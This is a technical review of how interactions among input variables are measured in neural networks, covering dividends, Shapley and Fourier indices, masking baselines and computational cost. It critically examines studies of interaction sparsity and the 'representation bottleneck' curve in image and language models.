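| AND | one, of order 3 | seven, of orders 1 to 3 | seven, of orders 1 to 3 |
| OR | seven, of orders 1 to 3 | one, of order 3 | seven, of orders 1 to 3 |
| XOR | seven, of orders 1 to 3 | seven, of orders 1 to 3 | one, of order 3 |

AND is a pure third-order interaction when measured by its dividends, but in its Fourier coefficients third-order interaction accounts for only one seventh of the variance. Single players together account for three sevenths, and pairs together account for the other three sevenths. Both descriptions are exact, so a statement such as "most of this model's interactions are of low order" means little unless the speaker names the basis.

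Ren and colleagues acknowledge that dividends can turn a single check into a large number of interactions, such as when a network recognizes sky by checking whether at least one of many image patches is blue. They suggest removing OR rules like this one first and calculating dividends for what is left. They also list parity tasks among the cases where a network may have many sizeable dividends.

Changing the reference point can have the same effect as changing the basis. Suppose a bank approves a loan only when an applicant meets three conditions. If we explain an approval by comparing the applicant with one who meets none, the only nonzero dividend is of order three. If we explain the rejection of someone who meets none by comparing them with an applicant who meets all three, the dividends are −1 for each condition, 1 for each pair and −1 for the triple, even though the bank's rule is the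 same. The Fourier coefficients are the same size in both comparisons, though some change sign.

The highest order of interaction is the same in every basis. The conversion formulas only add up terms for sets that contain T, so a function with no Fourier coefficients above order four has no dividends above order four, and vice versa. The same is true of OR patterns. But measurements of trained networks can only show that high-order terms are small, not that they are zero, and a term that is small in one basis can be large in another. A Fourier coefficient of 0.01 for a group of ten players adds about 10 to that group's dividend, because the formula multiplies it by 1,024.

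The Fourier basis is the natural choice for measuring the share of a model's behavior that lies above order four. The best approximation with terms up to order four keeps the Fourier coefficients up to that order. The share it misses is the sum of the squared coefficients above order four, divided by the variance. This is 1 minus the R-squared that Butler and colleagues use to measure faithfulness. With a maximum order of two, the best approximation of a three-input function has an R-squared of 0.86 for AND and OR, and 0 for XOR.

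The share of variance above order four can be large even for an easy rule. It is 62 percent for an AND of ten players, like the form with ten boxes to tick. The share describes how the output varies over random maskings, and for this rule 1,023 of the 1,024 possible maskings give an output of 0.

### What replaces a masked player

How the value function represents an absent variable can create or remove interactions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish two main ways to do this. The marginal approach replaces the absent variable with reference values, regardless of the other variables' values. The conditional approach averages over the cases that match the values of the variables still present. The two approaches give the same result only when the variables are statistically independent.

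Suppose a model outputs the first of two yes-or-no variables, where the second is always a copy of the first and each is 1 half the time. We want to explain an output of 1. With marginal replacement, keeping only the second variable leaves the average output at 0.5, so the interaction between the two is 1 − 1 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0. With conditional replacement, keeping only the second variable reveals the first, so the output is 1 and the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5. The model ignores the second variable, so this interaction comes from the data. Marginal replacement is therefore better for finding out what the model itself does. However, it can produce inputs unlike any the model has seen, such as a 1 for the first variable and a 0 for the second.

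### The argument over which index to use

Dhamdhere and colleagues object that the Shapley interaction index violates efficiency. They find that it gives some interactions what look like the wrong signs and exaggerates others. For AND, for example, the scores for the three players and three pairs total 2.5, although the output rises by only 1. One reply is that these scores are averages over contexts, so there is no need to add them up. A user can sensibly use the recursive definition to check whether one word usually strengthens another, but should not read the scores as portions of the output.

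Tsai and colleagues criticize both earlier approaches. In their view, the recursive axiom mainly serves to guarantee a unique answer, and the interaction distribution axiom favors the highest order too much, which makes the scores at every order worse. Dhamdhere and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They say that the highest-order scores mix effects of different orders, and that raising the maximum order reduces the mixing but makes the explanation longer. In return, each score below the maximum order has a single meaning.

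Faith-Shap's advantage is that it predicts the model's output well on partly masked inputs. For a three-player AND, its second-order formula gives −1/6 when one player remains and 1/6 when two do, while Shapley-Taylor gives 0 and 1/3. The true output is 0 in both cases, so Faith-Shap's total squared error over the six partial maskings is half that of Shapley-Taylor. However, Faith-Shap also gives each single player a score of −1/6. Taken literally, this score means that each player lowers the output, but no player in AND changes the output on its own.

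Sarpong and Commey think that asking which method is correct is usually a mistake, since every method rests on assumptions and choosing one means choosing which axioms to keep. The choice matters in practice, and they cite a comparison of six methods for scoring single variables on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Oh tested ways to distinguish an input that another input makes unnecessary from one that another input switches off. Using interaction values alone never worked, while a method that also examined each input's effect alone and in context worked about 75 percent of the time.

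An efficient index with a low maximum order can be misleading as a measure of interaction order. Its scores always sum to the right total for the full input, even when the model depends heavily on larger groups of variables, so readers can't tell from the scores that those groups were left out. The errors appear only when some variables are masked. A study that reports pairs should therefore also report how well they predict the model's outputs on randomly masked inputs.

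### What exact values cost

Computing the exact dividend of one group requires only the model's outputs for subsets of that group, so a group of four takes 16 runs. Computing all the dividends up to order four among 100 players takes about 4.1 million runs, and going to order five raises this to about 79 million, because the number of groups up to order d among n players grows roughly as nᵈ.

Shapley interactions, Banzhaf interactions and Fourier coefficients depend on every masking, so calculating them for n players generally takes 2ⁿ runs, which is about a million for 20 players and more than 10³⁰ for 100. Dhamdhere and colleagues avoid this by choosing the players with the largest individual scores and calculating interactions only among those. This can exclude important players. In an XOR of two players, for example, both have a Shapley value of 0, even though the output depends only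 on them.

Hasegawa and Okada (2025), in *Interaction Tensor SHAP*, argue that the difficulty comes from how the value function is represented, not from the index. A tensor network stores a huge table of outputs as many small linked tables. If the small tables form a chain, a computer can calculate Shapley-Taylor scores efficiently, doing much of the work in parallel. If the links can form any pattern, the problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logic puzzle, which has no known fast method. A trained neural network doesn't come as a chain, so the efficient method helps only if someone first finds a chain that reproduces the network's outputs.

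### Recent approximations

*Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2026) fits a tensor network to the model's behavior and calculates the scores from that network. To find the Shapley value of one player, the method treats all the others as partly present, to a degree t. The player's effect is then a polynomial in t, and the coefficient of each power of t is the total contribution from contexts of one size. Because the Shapley value weights contexts by size alone, it can be calculated from these totals. There are n unknown coefficients, which can be found by evaluating the polynomial at only n values of t.

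On standard small datasets, the method was 25 to 1,000 times faster than KernelSHAP-IQ, an earlier regression-based method, at similar accuracy. But its scores are exact only for the stand-in. For a group of k players, the amount of computation includes a factor of 2ᵏ, and the error can be as large as 2ᵏ times the stand-in's largest error on any masking. For a group of five, that factor is 32, so a stand-in that is good enough for single scores may be useless for interactions just above the limit of what people can follow.

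*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) uses decision trees as the stand-in. Its method, ProxySHAP, runs the model on a sample of maskings and fits trees that predict the model's output from which players remain. Each branch of a tree is a rule that gives a prediction when certain players are present and certain others are absent, and a short formula gives the interactions in that rule. ProxySPEX also fits trees but extracts Fourier coefficients from them, which can take far longer when the trees are deep.

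Across 54 datasets of tables, images, text and graphs, ProxySHAP had lower errors than ProxySPEX and KernelSHAP-IQ, often by orders of magnitude. For problems with up to 25 players, Thies and colleagues could calculate the true values by running every masking. For larger problems, they mostly used models whose structure allows the exact values to be calculated faster, such as trees. Many of the models behind their tabular data were also trees, which may favor a tree-based stand-in, but ProxySHAP had lower errors on other kinds of model too. The method also worked with more than 1,000 players, though only for interactions between pairs.

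Trees also limit the order of the interactions that can be found. Players can interact in a tree only if they occur on the same branch, so a tree with at most six splits on any branch contains no interaction above order six. Six is the default maximum depth in XGBoost, the tree-fitting software that Thies and colleagues use. A stand-in fitted at that depth would show no interaction of order ten even if the original model were an XOR of ten players.

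ProxySHAP can correct for what the trees miss by estimating interactions in the remaining error, but the sampling noise in this correction increases steeply with the order of the interaction. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction for problems with fewer than 30 players, or when the number of sampled maskings is much larger than n^(k−1), where n is the number of players and k is the order. For fifth-order interactions among 100 players, the second condition requires far more than 100 million runs of the model.

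## Masking experiments on images and short texts

With ten players there are only 1,024 maskings, so researchers can run a network on all of them and calculate every dividend exactly. Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has done this with images, tables, short texts and language models. The group's central claim is that only a few dozen of a trained network's dividends matter for a given input. If so, somebody could list nearly everything the network does with those ten players. Whether a person could follow each item on the list depends on how many players it involves, which the claim doesn't specify.

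### From ten words to a ranked list

The procedure comes from Jie Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*. They divide an input into n players and choose a neutral value for each, such as its average over the dataset. They then run the network on all 2ⁿ combinations of real and neutral values. For a classifier, the output is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the network's probability for the correct answer. They convert the outputs into dividends and rank these by absolute value. In one of their examples, "sit down and take it easy", the words "take", "it" and "easy" can have a large joint dividend because together they mean "calm down".

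Jie Ren and colleagues tried this on networks that classified film reviews, judged whether sentences were grammatical, or recognized handwritten digits and features of faces. They also used small networks trained on tables of census, bike-rental and television data. Across these tasks, a few dividends were large and most were close to zero. For most networks, 10 to 100 dividends were enough to approximate the outputs.

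An image has too many pixels to treat each one as a player, so the group works with about ten meaningful parts. For example, Qihan Ren and colleagues used motorbikes made of 2,500 points in space, grouped into nine parts such as the seat, the light and the front wheel. In one network, the light and front wheel together usually raised the output, while the front wheel, back frame and middle frame together usually lowered it.

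They also tested the language models OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B. Each model read at least the first 30 words of a paragraph from SQuAD, a collection of reading-comprehension passages, and predicted the next word. They masked only ten content words in each text. They counted a dividend as salient if it exceeded 5 percent of the largest one. Most sentences met the conditions of the group's sparsity proof, and these had on average 29 to 51 salient dividends out of 1,024, depending on the model. The number varied widely between sentences.

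### Why exact rebuilding proves nothing and sparsity does

Jie Ren and colleagues compared how well several kinds of explanation reproduce a network's outputs over all maskings. For one five-layer network, the mean squared error was 131 for Shapley values, 236 for second-order Shapley-Taylor scores, and about 0.00000000001 for the full set of dividends.

The full set of dividends exactly rebuilds even a table of random numbers, so this comparison is not evidence about the network. The tiny error comes from rounding. Shapley values are less accurate because there are only n of them to describe 2ⁿ outputs.

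Sparsity is informative because most functions don't have it. If the 1,024 outputs were independent random numbers, roughly two thirds of the dividends would exceed 5 percent of the largest. In the language models, only 3 to 5 percent did, so the models' outputs are far more regular than chance. But a score that adds up a weight for each word would be even sparser, with at most ten nonzero dividends, so sparsity alone doesn't show that the network responds to groups of words.

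Better evidence comes from networks that learned known rules. Jie Ren and colleagues trained two five-layer networks on formulas built from AND and OR, then checked whether the largest dividends belonged to the right groups of variables. They measured overlap as the number of groups on both the true and measured lists, divided by the number on at least one of them. The overlap was 0.97 for one network and 0.98 for the other, compared with 0.87 and 0.90 for Shapley interactions and 0.35 for second-order Shapley-Taylor scores. The test favors dividends because they work best on rules of this kind.

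How well a short list rebuilds the output also depends on the measure. One of the group's measures takes the total size of the dividends on the list and divides it by that total plus the error on the unmasked input. Suppose the output is 3 and the list contains dividends of +10 and −9. They predict an output of 1, which is a third of the true value, but the measure gives 19/21, or 90 percent. An R-squared over all maskings, like the one Butler and colleagues use, would expose the error. (The group's method for choosing which dividends to keep does take every masking into account.)

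### The orders of the strong dividends

A short list of interactions can still include ones that involve many variables. Qihan Ren and colleagues therefore plotted the strength of interactions by order, meaning the number of variables involved, for the three language models. High-order interactions usually had strengths close to zero. The researchers find this unsurprising, because an AND among 100 variables would disappear if any one of them were masked, and such a fragile pattern is probably an accident of the training data.

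The plots are encouraging, but interactions that are weak on average can still have a large total strength if there are many of them. Ten words form 45 pairs and 252 groups of five. If a typical group of five were a fifth as strong as a typical pair, the groups of five would have slightly more total strength than the pairs.

The plots also show the interactions after a cleaning step. Small errors in the output grow quickly in high-order dividends, so the method shifts each output by up to 4 percent of the difference between the outputs with nothing masked and with everything masked, using the shifts that minimize the interactions' total size. A fifth-order dividend combines 32 outputs, so these shifts can change it by up to 1.28 times that difference. The cleaning could therefore erase a fifth-order dividend as large as the effect of all ten words together.

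This matters less than it seems to for someone who wants a simple account of the network. If the interactions above order four add up to almost nothing after cleaning, an account made only of small groups comes within about 4 percent of that difference on every masking. That would be a strong result. The plots make it plausible, but they show only that individual high-order interactions are weak, not that their sum is small.

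### What the sparsity proof assumes

Qihan Ren and colleagues prove that a network has few salient dividends if three conditions hold.

The first assumption is that no interaction has an order above some number M, which is smaller than the number of players. They assume this directly, and also show that it follows if all the network's derivatives above order M are zero. That is a stronger assumption, so the limit on order is still assumed rather than proved. In their experiments M is 9 and there are ten words, so the limit rules out only the single dividend that involves all ten. The proof concerns the number of interactions, and would still hold if all of them had order nine.

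The second condition is that the average output over all sets of the same size rises as more players remain unmasked. Individual words may still lower the output.

The third condition limits how fast the average output falls when the experimenter masks more players. Let ū(m) be the average output with m players kept, minus the output with everything masked. For any smaller number m′, the condition is

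ū(m′) ≥ (m′/m)^p · ū(m)

for some positive constant p. If p is 1, keeping half the players preserves at least half of the average gain. If p is 1.5, it preserves at least 35 percent. The measured values for the language models were around 0.9 to 1.5. For a small network trained to tell whether a string of ten digits had an odd number of 1s, p was between about 10 and 20. At a p of 10, half the players might preserve only a thousandth of the gain.

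The proof starts from an identity. Let A(k) be the sum of all dividends of order k. A random set of m players contains any particular group of k with probability C(m,k)/C(n,k), where C(n,k) is the number of groups of k among n players, so

ū(m) = Σ [C(m,k) / C(n,k)] · A(k), summed over the orders k

The second and third conditions keep ū(m) between zero and m^p times ū(1). The sums A(k) must satisfy these limits for many values of m at once, so they cannot be very large. Qihan Ren and colleagues show that the sums grow no faster than n^(p+δ), where the limit on δ depends on the dividends. If all the dividends of order k have the same sign and every salient one is at least τ in size, there can be at most |A(k)|/τ salient dividends of that order.

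When dividends of opposite sign partly cancel, A(k) understates their total size, and the limit must be divided by the share that doesn't cancel. If only 1 percent remains, the limit is 100 times higher. The proof is therefore weakest for a network with many strong interactions that cancel each other.

| | OPT-1.3B | LLaMA-7B | Aquila-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences that meet the second condition | 90% | 85% | 87% |
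| Average salient dividends in those sentences | 29 | 51 | 30 |
| Average salient dividends in the other sentences | 43 | 80 | 66 |
| Average upper limit from the proof | 198 | 293 | 184 |

The measured numbers are well below the limits. Even sentences that break the second condition have few salient dividends, so the conditions, though sufficient for sparsity, are evidently not necessary. The experimenters left out sentences where the model predicted a function word such as "the" or where masking all ten words made little difference. The percentages in the table therefore cover only sentences in which the ten words clearly helped the model make its prediction, and these are the most likely to meet the second condition.

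Qihan Ren and colleagues conclude that sparsity comes from the task more than from the network's design. A network that must give sensible answers when part of the input is hidden can't depend on many fragile combinations of input variables. The argument doesn't cover tasks where every input always matters, such as parity, or outputs that rise and fall like a sine wave as more input variables are revealed.

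### Separating AND from OR

One OR rule can produce many dividends, so the group's more recent studies measure OR interactions separately. In a review that contains "boring" and "disappointing", either word may be enough to make the verdict negative. The formula for an OR interaction applies the usual alternating sum to the outputs when the players in T are masked instead of kept:

I_or(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(N∖T), summed over every set T inside S

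where N∖T is the set of all players outside T. The method splits each output into two parts, v/2 + γ and v/2 − γ, and describes the first part with AND interactions and the second with OR interactions. It may choose a different γ for every masking.

This freedom means that the answer is not unique. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, give the example

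(x₁ AND x₂ AND x₃) + (x₂ AND x₃) + (x₃ AND x₄) + (x₄ OR x₅)

This can be written as three AND interactions and one OR interaction, or as six AND interactions, because x₄ OR x₅ equals x₄ + x₅ − (x₄ AND x₅). The method chooses between such descriptions by looking for the values of γ that minimize the total size of all the interactions, which favors short lists.

Some of the sparsity comes from the method, which is designed to find short lists of interactions, but most of it must come from the models. With ten players, there are 2,046 possible AND and OR interactions but only 1,023 outputs to match, apart from the constant. For any function, at least one solution with the smallest total magnitude therefore has at least half of the interactions at zero. In language models, the group typically finds 50 to 150 interactions per prompt, far below the limit of about a thousand that the method alone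 guarantees.

Which interactions are on the list is less certain than how many there are. Chen and colleagues ran the extraction twice on the same sentence and the same trained network, BERT, starting from different values of γ. Only 21 percent of the 100 strongest interactions from each run appeared in both sets. Because the network had not changed, the differences came entirely from the fitting. If a doctor used such a list to understand what a risk model had learned, rerunning the extraction from a different starting value might produce a mostly different list.

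Their remedy is to analyze two networks together. For each group of players, the new method penalizes only the stronger of the two networks' interactions, so the second network can have the same interaction with little added penalty. This made the lists steadier, with more overlap between a smaller and a larger BERT, between LLaMA and OPT-1.3B, and between two image networks of different design, ResNet-20 and VGG-16. However, because the method rewards agreement, it can't independently measure how much two networks agree.

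### Comparing language models

In *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (June 2026), Lou, Yan and colleagues compared pairs of open language models with up to about 14 billion parameters. The models included several generations of Qwen and LLaMA, along with Gemma, Phi-4, Falcon and the much older BERT. The prompts were 20 sentence openings from financial texts and 20 from Wikipedia. For each pair of models, the researchers chose a next word that both ranked highly, masked ten content words in every combination, and extracted AND and OR interactions from each model's score for that word. In one prompt, "strong" and "spatial" together added 0.87 to the score for "variation".

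An interaction counted as shared if both models had the same type of interaction among the same words and with the same sign, even if its size differed. On average, a model had between 2 and 22 shared interactions per prompt and between 58 and 78 unshared ones, so at most just over a quarter of its interactions were shared. Shared interactions were stronger than unshared ones and were concentrated at lower orders.

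In the study, shared interactions account for 61 to 77 percent of the prediction score when both models are relatively advanced. This is a share of the net score, after positive and negative effects have canceled. Suppose the shared interactions add 2 to the score, while 30 unshared ones add 0.5 each and another 29 subtract 0.5 each. The unshared ones add only 0.5 on net, so the shared ones account for 80 percent of the score, even though the unshared effects are almost 15 times as large in total when their signs are ignored.

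Lou and colleagues regard the canceling interactions as something like noise, and they cite work that links such interactions to the later, overfitting stage of training. Noise would cancel in this way, but the interactions of a real rule can too. The seven dividends of the three-player XOR sum to only 1, although their absolute values total 13, and describing the rule exactly in dividends requires all seven. Interactions that cancel when the whole input is present can also matter a great deal when part of it is missing.

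Chen and colleagues also found that low-order interactions were more often shared. If models agree mainly on small groups, what they have in common is roughly what people can follow. But measurement error or chance could also explain the finding. Errors grow with order, so two models could have the same fifth-order interaction and the measurements might miss it in one of them. Chance matches are also more likely for small groups. If each model had ten salient pairs picked at random from the 45 available, about two would match. With ten random groups of five from the 252 available, the expected number of matches is 0.4.

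Some of the disagreement between models may also come from differences between runs of the fitting method. Lou and colleagues extracted each model's interactions separately, using the same preference for short lists that gave 21 percent overlap in Chen and colleagues' test on a single network. Repeating the extraction on one model and counting the matches at each order would show how much overlap to expect between identical models. Until someone does that, the finding that advanced models share more interactions than older ones is more secure than any particular percentage, because both groups were measured with the same method.

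### Masked inputs and neutral values

All of these studies give networks inputs that differ from their training data. A language model does not normally process sentences whose content words have been replaced by identical blanks. The problem is worst for interactions among only a few variables, which are the ones people could follow. For example, the dividend of a pair among ten words is calculated from four runs, each with at least eight of the words missing.

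The group answers that networks in practical use have to cope with hidden information, such as a partly covered object in a photograph, and that a well-trained network does this well. This is convincing for images but less so for text, although the language-model experiments leave at least 20 other words in place, so the model always receives some text.

The choice of neutral value also affects which interactions can be found. If a white digit is on a black background, replacing a black patch with black changes nothing, so the patch can't take part in any interaction. Replacing it with gray may add what looks like a faint stroke. Jie Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the best neutral value is still an open question. In one experiment, they started from the average and adjusted each value by up to a tenth of a standard deviation to make the dividends sparser. These small adjustments usually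 reduced the number of strong dividends.

*Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values on a DNN?* (2023), another paper from the group, is about whether masking a variable represents its absence. As Qihan Ren and colleagues describe it, the paper uses sparsity to define the best neutral value, which gives a definite rule where there was none. But if experimenters choose the neutral value because it makes interactions sparse, they can't count all of the sparsity as a discovery about the network. A value that produces a short list of interactions may also still carry information. Sparsity found with ordinary averages or fixed blanks is cleaner evidence.

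Researchers also decide which words are players. Qihan Ren and colleagues excluded words with little meaning using a standard list of function words, which includes "no" and "not". These are among the words most likely to interact with others, as "never" does with "fails". An excluded word stays in the text as part of the background, so its interactions become part of the players' effects. If "never" were in the background of the film review, its three-way interaction with "fails" and "impress" would look like a two-way interaction between "fails" and "impress".

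The group has tested one such choice, the patch size. In pictures of handwritten digits, enlarging the patches from 3 by 3 pixels to 7 by 7 made no clear difference to how sparse the interactions were. This suggests that the number of interactions doesn't depend heavily on patch size, but it doesn't settle their order, which depends on what counts as one unit.

Fixing a variable can lower the highest order of interaction in a function but can never raise it. Experiments that vary only ten chosen words and hold the rest of a longer text fixed can therefore miss interactions among many words, but apart from noise, they cannot create them.

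## How context size affects interactions between two inputs

A photograph cut into 256 patches can be masked in about 10⁷⁷ ways, so nobody can calculate all its dividends. For inputs this large, Quanshi Zhang's group measures how strongly two players interact, on average, when a given number of the others are visible. In many kinds of network, the interaction is strong when almost none or almost all of the others are visible, and weak when about half are. The group concludes that networks learn very simple and very complex interactions but few in between. "Complex" here refers to how many players are visible, not how many interact, so a complex interaction need not involve dozens of patches, which would be far beyond what people can follow.

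Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Technical Note*, describe the measure with the example of two eyes in a picture of a face. How the eyes interact depends on how much of the face is visible around them. For any players i and j, the experimenter leaves m of the other players visible and masks the rest. The visible ones are the context, S. The usual four-term subtraction gives the interaction of i and j in that context, and the measure is its average over all contexts of the same size:

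I^(m)(i,j) = average of [v(S∪{i,j}) − v(S∪{i}) − v(S∪{j}) + v(S)] over every context S of m players

With n players, m ranges from 0 to n − 2. At m = 0, the measure is the pair's dividend. Averaging it over all values of m gives the pair's Shapley interaction index.

Zhang and colleagues call m the "order" of the interaction, and later papers, such as *Game-Theoretic Understanding of Misclassification* (2022), use the same name. "Order" is easy to confuse with the number of variables that interact, so "context size" is a safer name.

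### The U-shaped curve

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs*, measured the interaction at 13 context sizes. They divided each image into a 16-by-16 grid and masked patches with an average pixel value. They took 200 pairs of nearby patches from each of 50 correctly classified images, and sampled 100 random contexts of each size for every pair. They then averaged the absolute values of I^(m)(i,j) over pairs and images, and divided by the mean across context sizes. The resulting curve shows only relative strength, not whether a network's interactions are strong or weak overall.

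The networks were AlexNet, VGG-16 and several ResNets, trained on three standard photo datasets, and two smaller networks trained on tables with 10 or 12 variables. Interactions were usually strong when the context held less than a tenth of the players or more than nine tenths, and weak when it held about half. Deng and colleagues called this pattern the representation bottleneck.

In *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) report the same U shape in many more networks. They added five vision transformers, five networks that classify three-dimensional shapes from points, and four language models, including BERT, on tasks such as judging film reviews. The shape was present by the tenth pass through the training data and changed little afterwards.

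In 2021, Deng and colleagues also contrasted networks with people. They said a person recognizes little from a few scattered patches of a picture, learns a lot from a medium number, and gains almost nothing from the last few, which is roughly the reverse of the networks' curve. They did not test this on people. Recognizing pictures also depends on automatic vision, which Halford and colleagues exclude from the four-variable limit.

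### What the curve implies about interaction order

We can work out how the curve relates to interaction order by writing each output as a sum of dividends. The four-term subtraction cancels every dividend that doesn't include both i and j. What remains is the dividends of sets made up of i, j and some group T of players in the context. A random context of size m contains all of T with probability C(m,|T|)/C(n−2,|T|), by the same counting as in the group's sparsity proof. Therefore

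I^(m)(i,j) = Σ I(T∪{i,j}) · C(m,|T|) / C(n−2,|T|), summed over every group T of other players

Here I without a superscript is a dividend. If a network has only pairwise interactions, T is always empty and the curve is flat. If it has only three-way interactions, T is always a single player and the fraction is m/(n−2), so the curve rises in a straight line from zero and is highest when everything is visible. It rises because the third member of a group is visible more often when more players are visible. A network with nothing above order three can therefore have its strongest "high-order" values at the largest context size.

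Zhang and colleagues recognized this in 2020, describing I^(m)(i,j) as a "mixture" of interactions of different orders. They proposed a purified version that averages only the dividends of groups with exactly m players besides i and j. (Their conversion formula has the binomial coefficient upside down.) Deng and colleagues used the mixed version for their curves. In 2021 they also linked it to dividends, but only for the sum over all context sizes, so the link doesn't show how the value at each size depends on order.

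Several very different functions of ten players illustrate the problem. The strengths below are for a pair that takes part in the interaction, as a share of the pair's largest value:

| Function | Highest order | m = 0 | m = 4 | m = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND of two players | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AND of three players | 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| AND of all ten players | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Parity of all ten players | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
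| Every pair has dividend −1, every triple +1/4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The parity of ten inputs and an AND of two produce the same flat curve of interaction strength against context size. Another function has a perfect U-shaped curve but no interactions among more than three inputs. Its pairwise interactions lower the output, its three-way interactions raise it, and the two effects cancel when half of the other inputs are visible.

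A U-shaped curve doesn't require the signs to be arranged so neatly. When no interaction involves more than three inputs, each pair's values lie on a straight line from the smallest context to the largest. If the values at the two ends are independent and normally distributed around zero, with equal spread across pairs, the average strength in the middle is 71 percent of the strength at the ends. A shallow U can therefore come from interactions simple enough for a person to follow. But if the dip is larger than the measurement error, the network can't have only pairwise interactions.

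This also explains how two of the group's findings can both be true of the same model, though they appear to conflict. Qihan Ren and colleagues found weak high-order dividends in language models, while Deng and colleagues found strong "high-order" interactions in BERT.

### The theorem behind the dip

Deng and colleagues attribute the dip to the number of contexts averaged at each size. With eight other players, there is only one context of size 0 and one of size 8, but 70 of size 4. If the interaction varies between contexts, its values have more opportunity to cancel out in the averages for middle sizes.

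Their proof starts from an equation that rebuilds the network's output from its pairwise values:

v(N) = v(∅) + Σ [v({i}) − v(∅)] + Σ w^(m) I^(m)(i,j), with w^(m) = (n−1−m) / [n(n−1)]

The first sum covers single players, and the second covers every ordered pair and every context size. Each training step changes the network's parameters in proportion to the gradient of the output, which is how fast the output changes as each parameter changes. The equation splits this step into one part for each pair and context size, and each part contains an average of gradients over all C(n−2,m) contexts.

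The theorem assumes that these gradients average zero over pairs and contexts. The proof also treats gradients from different contexts as independent and gives them the same variance at every context size. An average of k independent quantities with mean zero typically has a size proportional to 1/√k, so the strength of learning at context size m is proportional to

(n−m−1) / √C(n−2,m)

The predicted U is lopsided because the weight w^(m) falls steadily as the context grows. For n = 10, if the strength at m = 0 is 1, it is about 0.07 at m = 4 and 0.11 at m = 8. One of the tables in the 2021 study has ten variables, yet Deng and colleagues report that interactions in large contexts were stronger for tables than for images. They suggest that classifying tabular data may depend more on such interactions.

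With 256 patches, the formula puts the middle of the curve at about 10⁻³⁸ times the height of the left end, which is too small to measure. Deng and colleagues therefore replace n, the number of players, with a smaller number, arguing that networks represent their inputs redundantly and so have fewer effective dimensions. The formula then fits the measured curves well, but this is weaker evidence for the theorem than if the number of players alone had predicted their shape.

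They also tested the zero-mean assumption on a ResNet-18, using about 100,000 gradients from its first layer and the five directions in which the gradients varied most. The means were small compared with the spread of individual gradients, but the theorem requires them to be small compared with the spread that remains after averaging over contexts. In one direction, with half the patches visible, the mean was 0.0042 and the spread was 0.57. If that mean is real, it outweighs the random part once an average includes more than about 18,000 contexts. An image with 256 patches has about 10⁷⁵ contexts of this size, so 100,000 gradients are far too few to show that a mean is close enough to zero.

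The assumption that gradients from different contexts are independent is harder to defend, because contexts of the same size overlap and the network processes all of them with the same parameters. If these gradients had a correlation of only 0.01, averaging could never reduce their spread below a tenth of its original size. In a model with only pairwise interactions, a pair's gradient is identical in every context, so nothing cancels. Assuming independence therefore excludes the simplest interactions.

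### Averaging random outputs also makes a U

The same arithmetic suggests a test that doesn't come from Deng and colleagues. Suppose a computer assigns an independent random number to every masking, so that there is no network and nothing to learn. For one pair in one context, the subtraction combines four of these numbers. Two different contexts of the same size use eight different numbers, so their results are independent, and the average again shrinks as one over the square root of the number of contexts. For ten players, the calculation gives:

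| Context size m | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of contexts | 1 | 8 | 28 | 56 | 70 | 56 | 28 | 8 | 1 |
| Strength, by the theorem | 1 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Strength, random outputs | 1 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 1 |

Random outputs produce a symmetric U-shaped curve, so the shape alone is not evidence that a network has learned small-context and large-context interactions but failed to learn the rest. Neither the 2021 paper nor the main text of the 2025 paper includes a control with random outputs. Deng and colleagues found in 2021 that resampling the contexts changed their estimates by less than 5 percent, which shows that the curve is repeatable but not what causes it.

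Interactions in real networks are strong over a wider range of context sizes than they would be if the outputs were random. With 256 patches and 100 sampled contexts, random outputs would give full strength only at the two extreme sizes and about a tenth of it everywhere in between. The measured strength stays high until contexts contain about a tenth of the patches. One likely reason is that similar maskings have similar outputs. Two random contexts that each contain 5 percent of the patches, or 95 percent, differ in about 25 patches, while two that each contain half differ in about 127. Effects from very different contexts are more likely to cancel, so averaging would still produce a smoother dip in the middle.

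The gradient measurements support this explanation. After 40 passes through the training data, the spread of individual gradients in the main direction was 0.40 with 5 percent of patches visible, 0.87 with half visible and 1.55 with 95 percent visible, so there was no dip before averaging. These are gradients in a single network, not interactions, but they suggest that a pair of inputs can matter as much in a medium-sized context as in a small one. The pair may help in some contexts and hurt in others.

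Deng and colleagues would probably accept much of this, since their theorem also relies on cancellation. But they also conclude that networks have difficulty learning medium-context interactions. An experimenter could test this by taking the absolute value in each context before averaging over contexts, which requires no additional runs of the network. If the dip disappeared, the network would be using the pair in those contexts, and only the sign of the effect would be unstable.

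### Untrained networks and molecules

An untrained network is another useful control because its parameters are still random. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) used untrained networks as their baseline in *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks*. They found that training seldom moved the curve far from this baseline in convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition that includes AlexNet, VGG-16 and the ResNets. If that holds for the networks in the 2021 study, much of the U shape on images was there before training.

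Graph neural networks, which process objects and the links between them, behaved differently. Wu and colleagues tested two, EGNN and Molformer, on molecules and on simulated systems of moving particles. For one set of molecules, the untrained networks had their strongest interactions when at most 30 percent of the atoms were present. After training, EGNN's interactions were strongest with 50 to 80 percent present, the range where the bottleneck should be. Wu and colleagues think this is because medium-sized groups of atoms determine many of a molecule's properties. On one particle task, the trained EGNN's interactions were strongest with 70 to 90 percent of the particles present.

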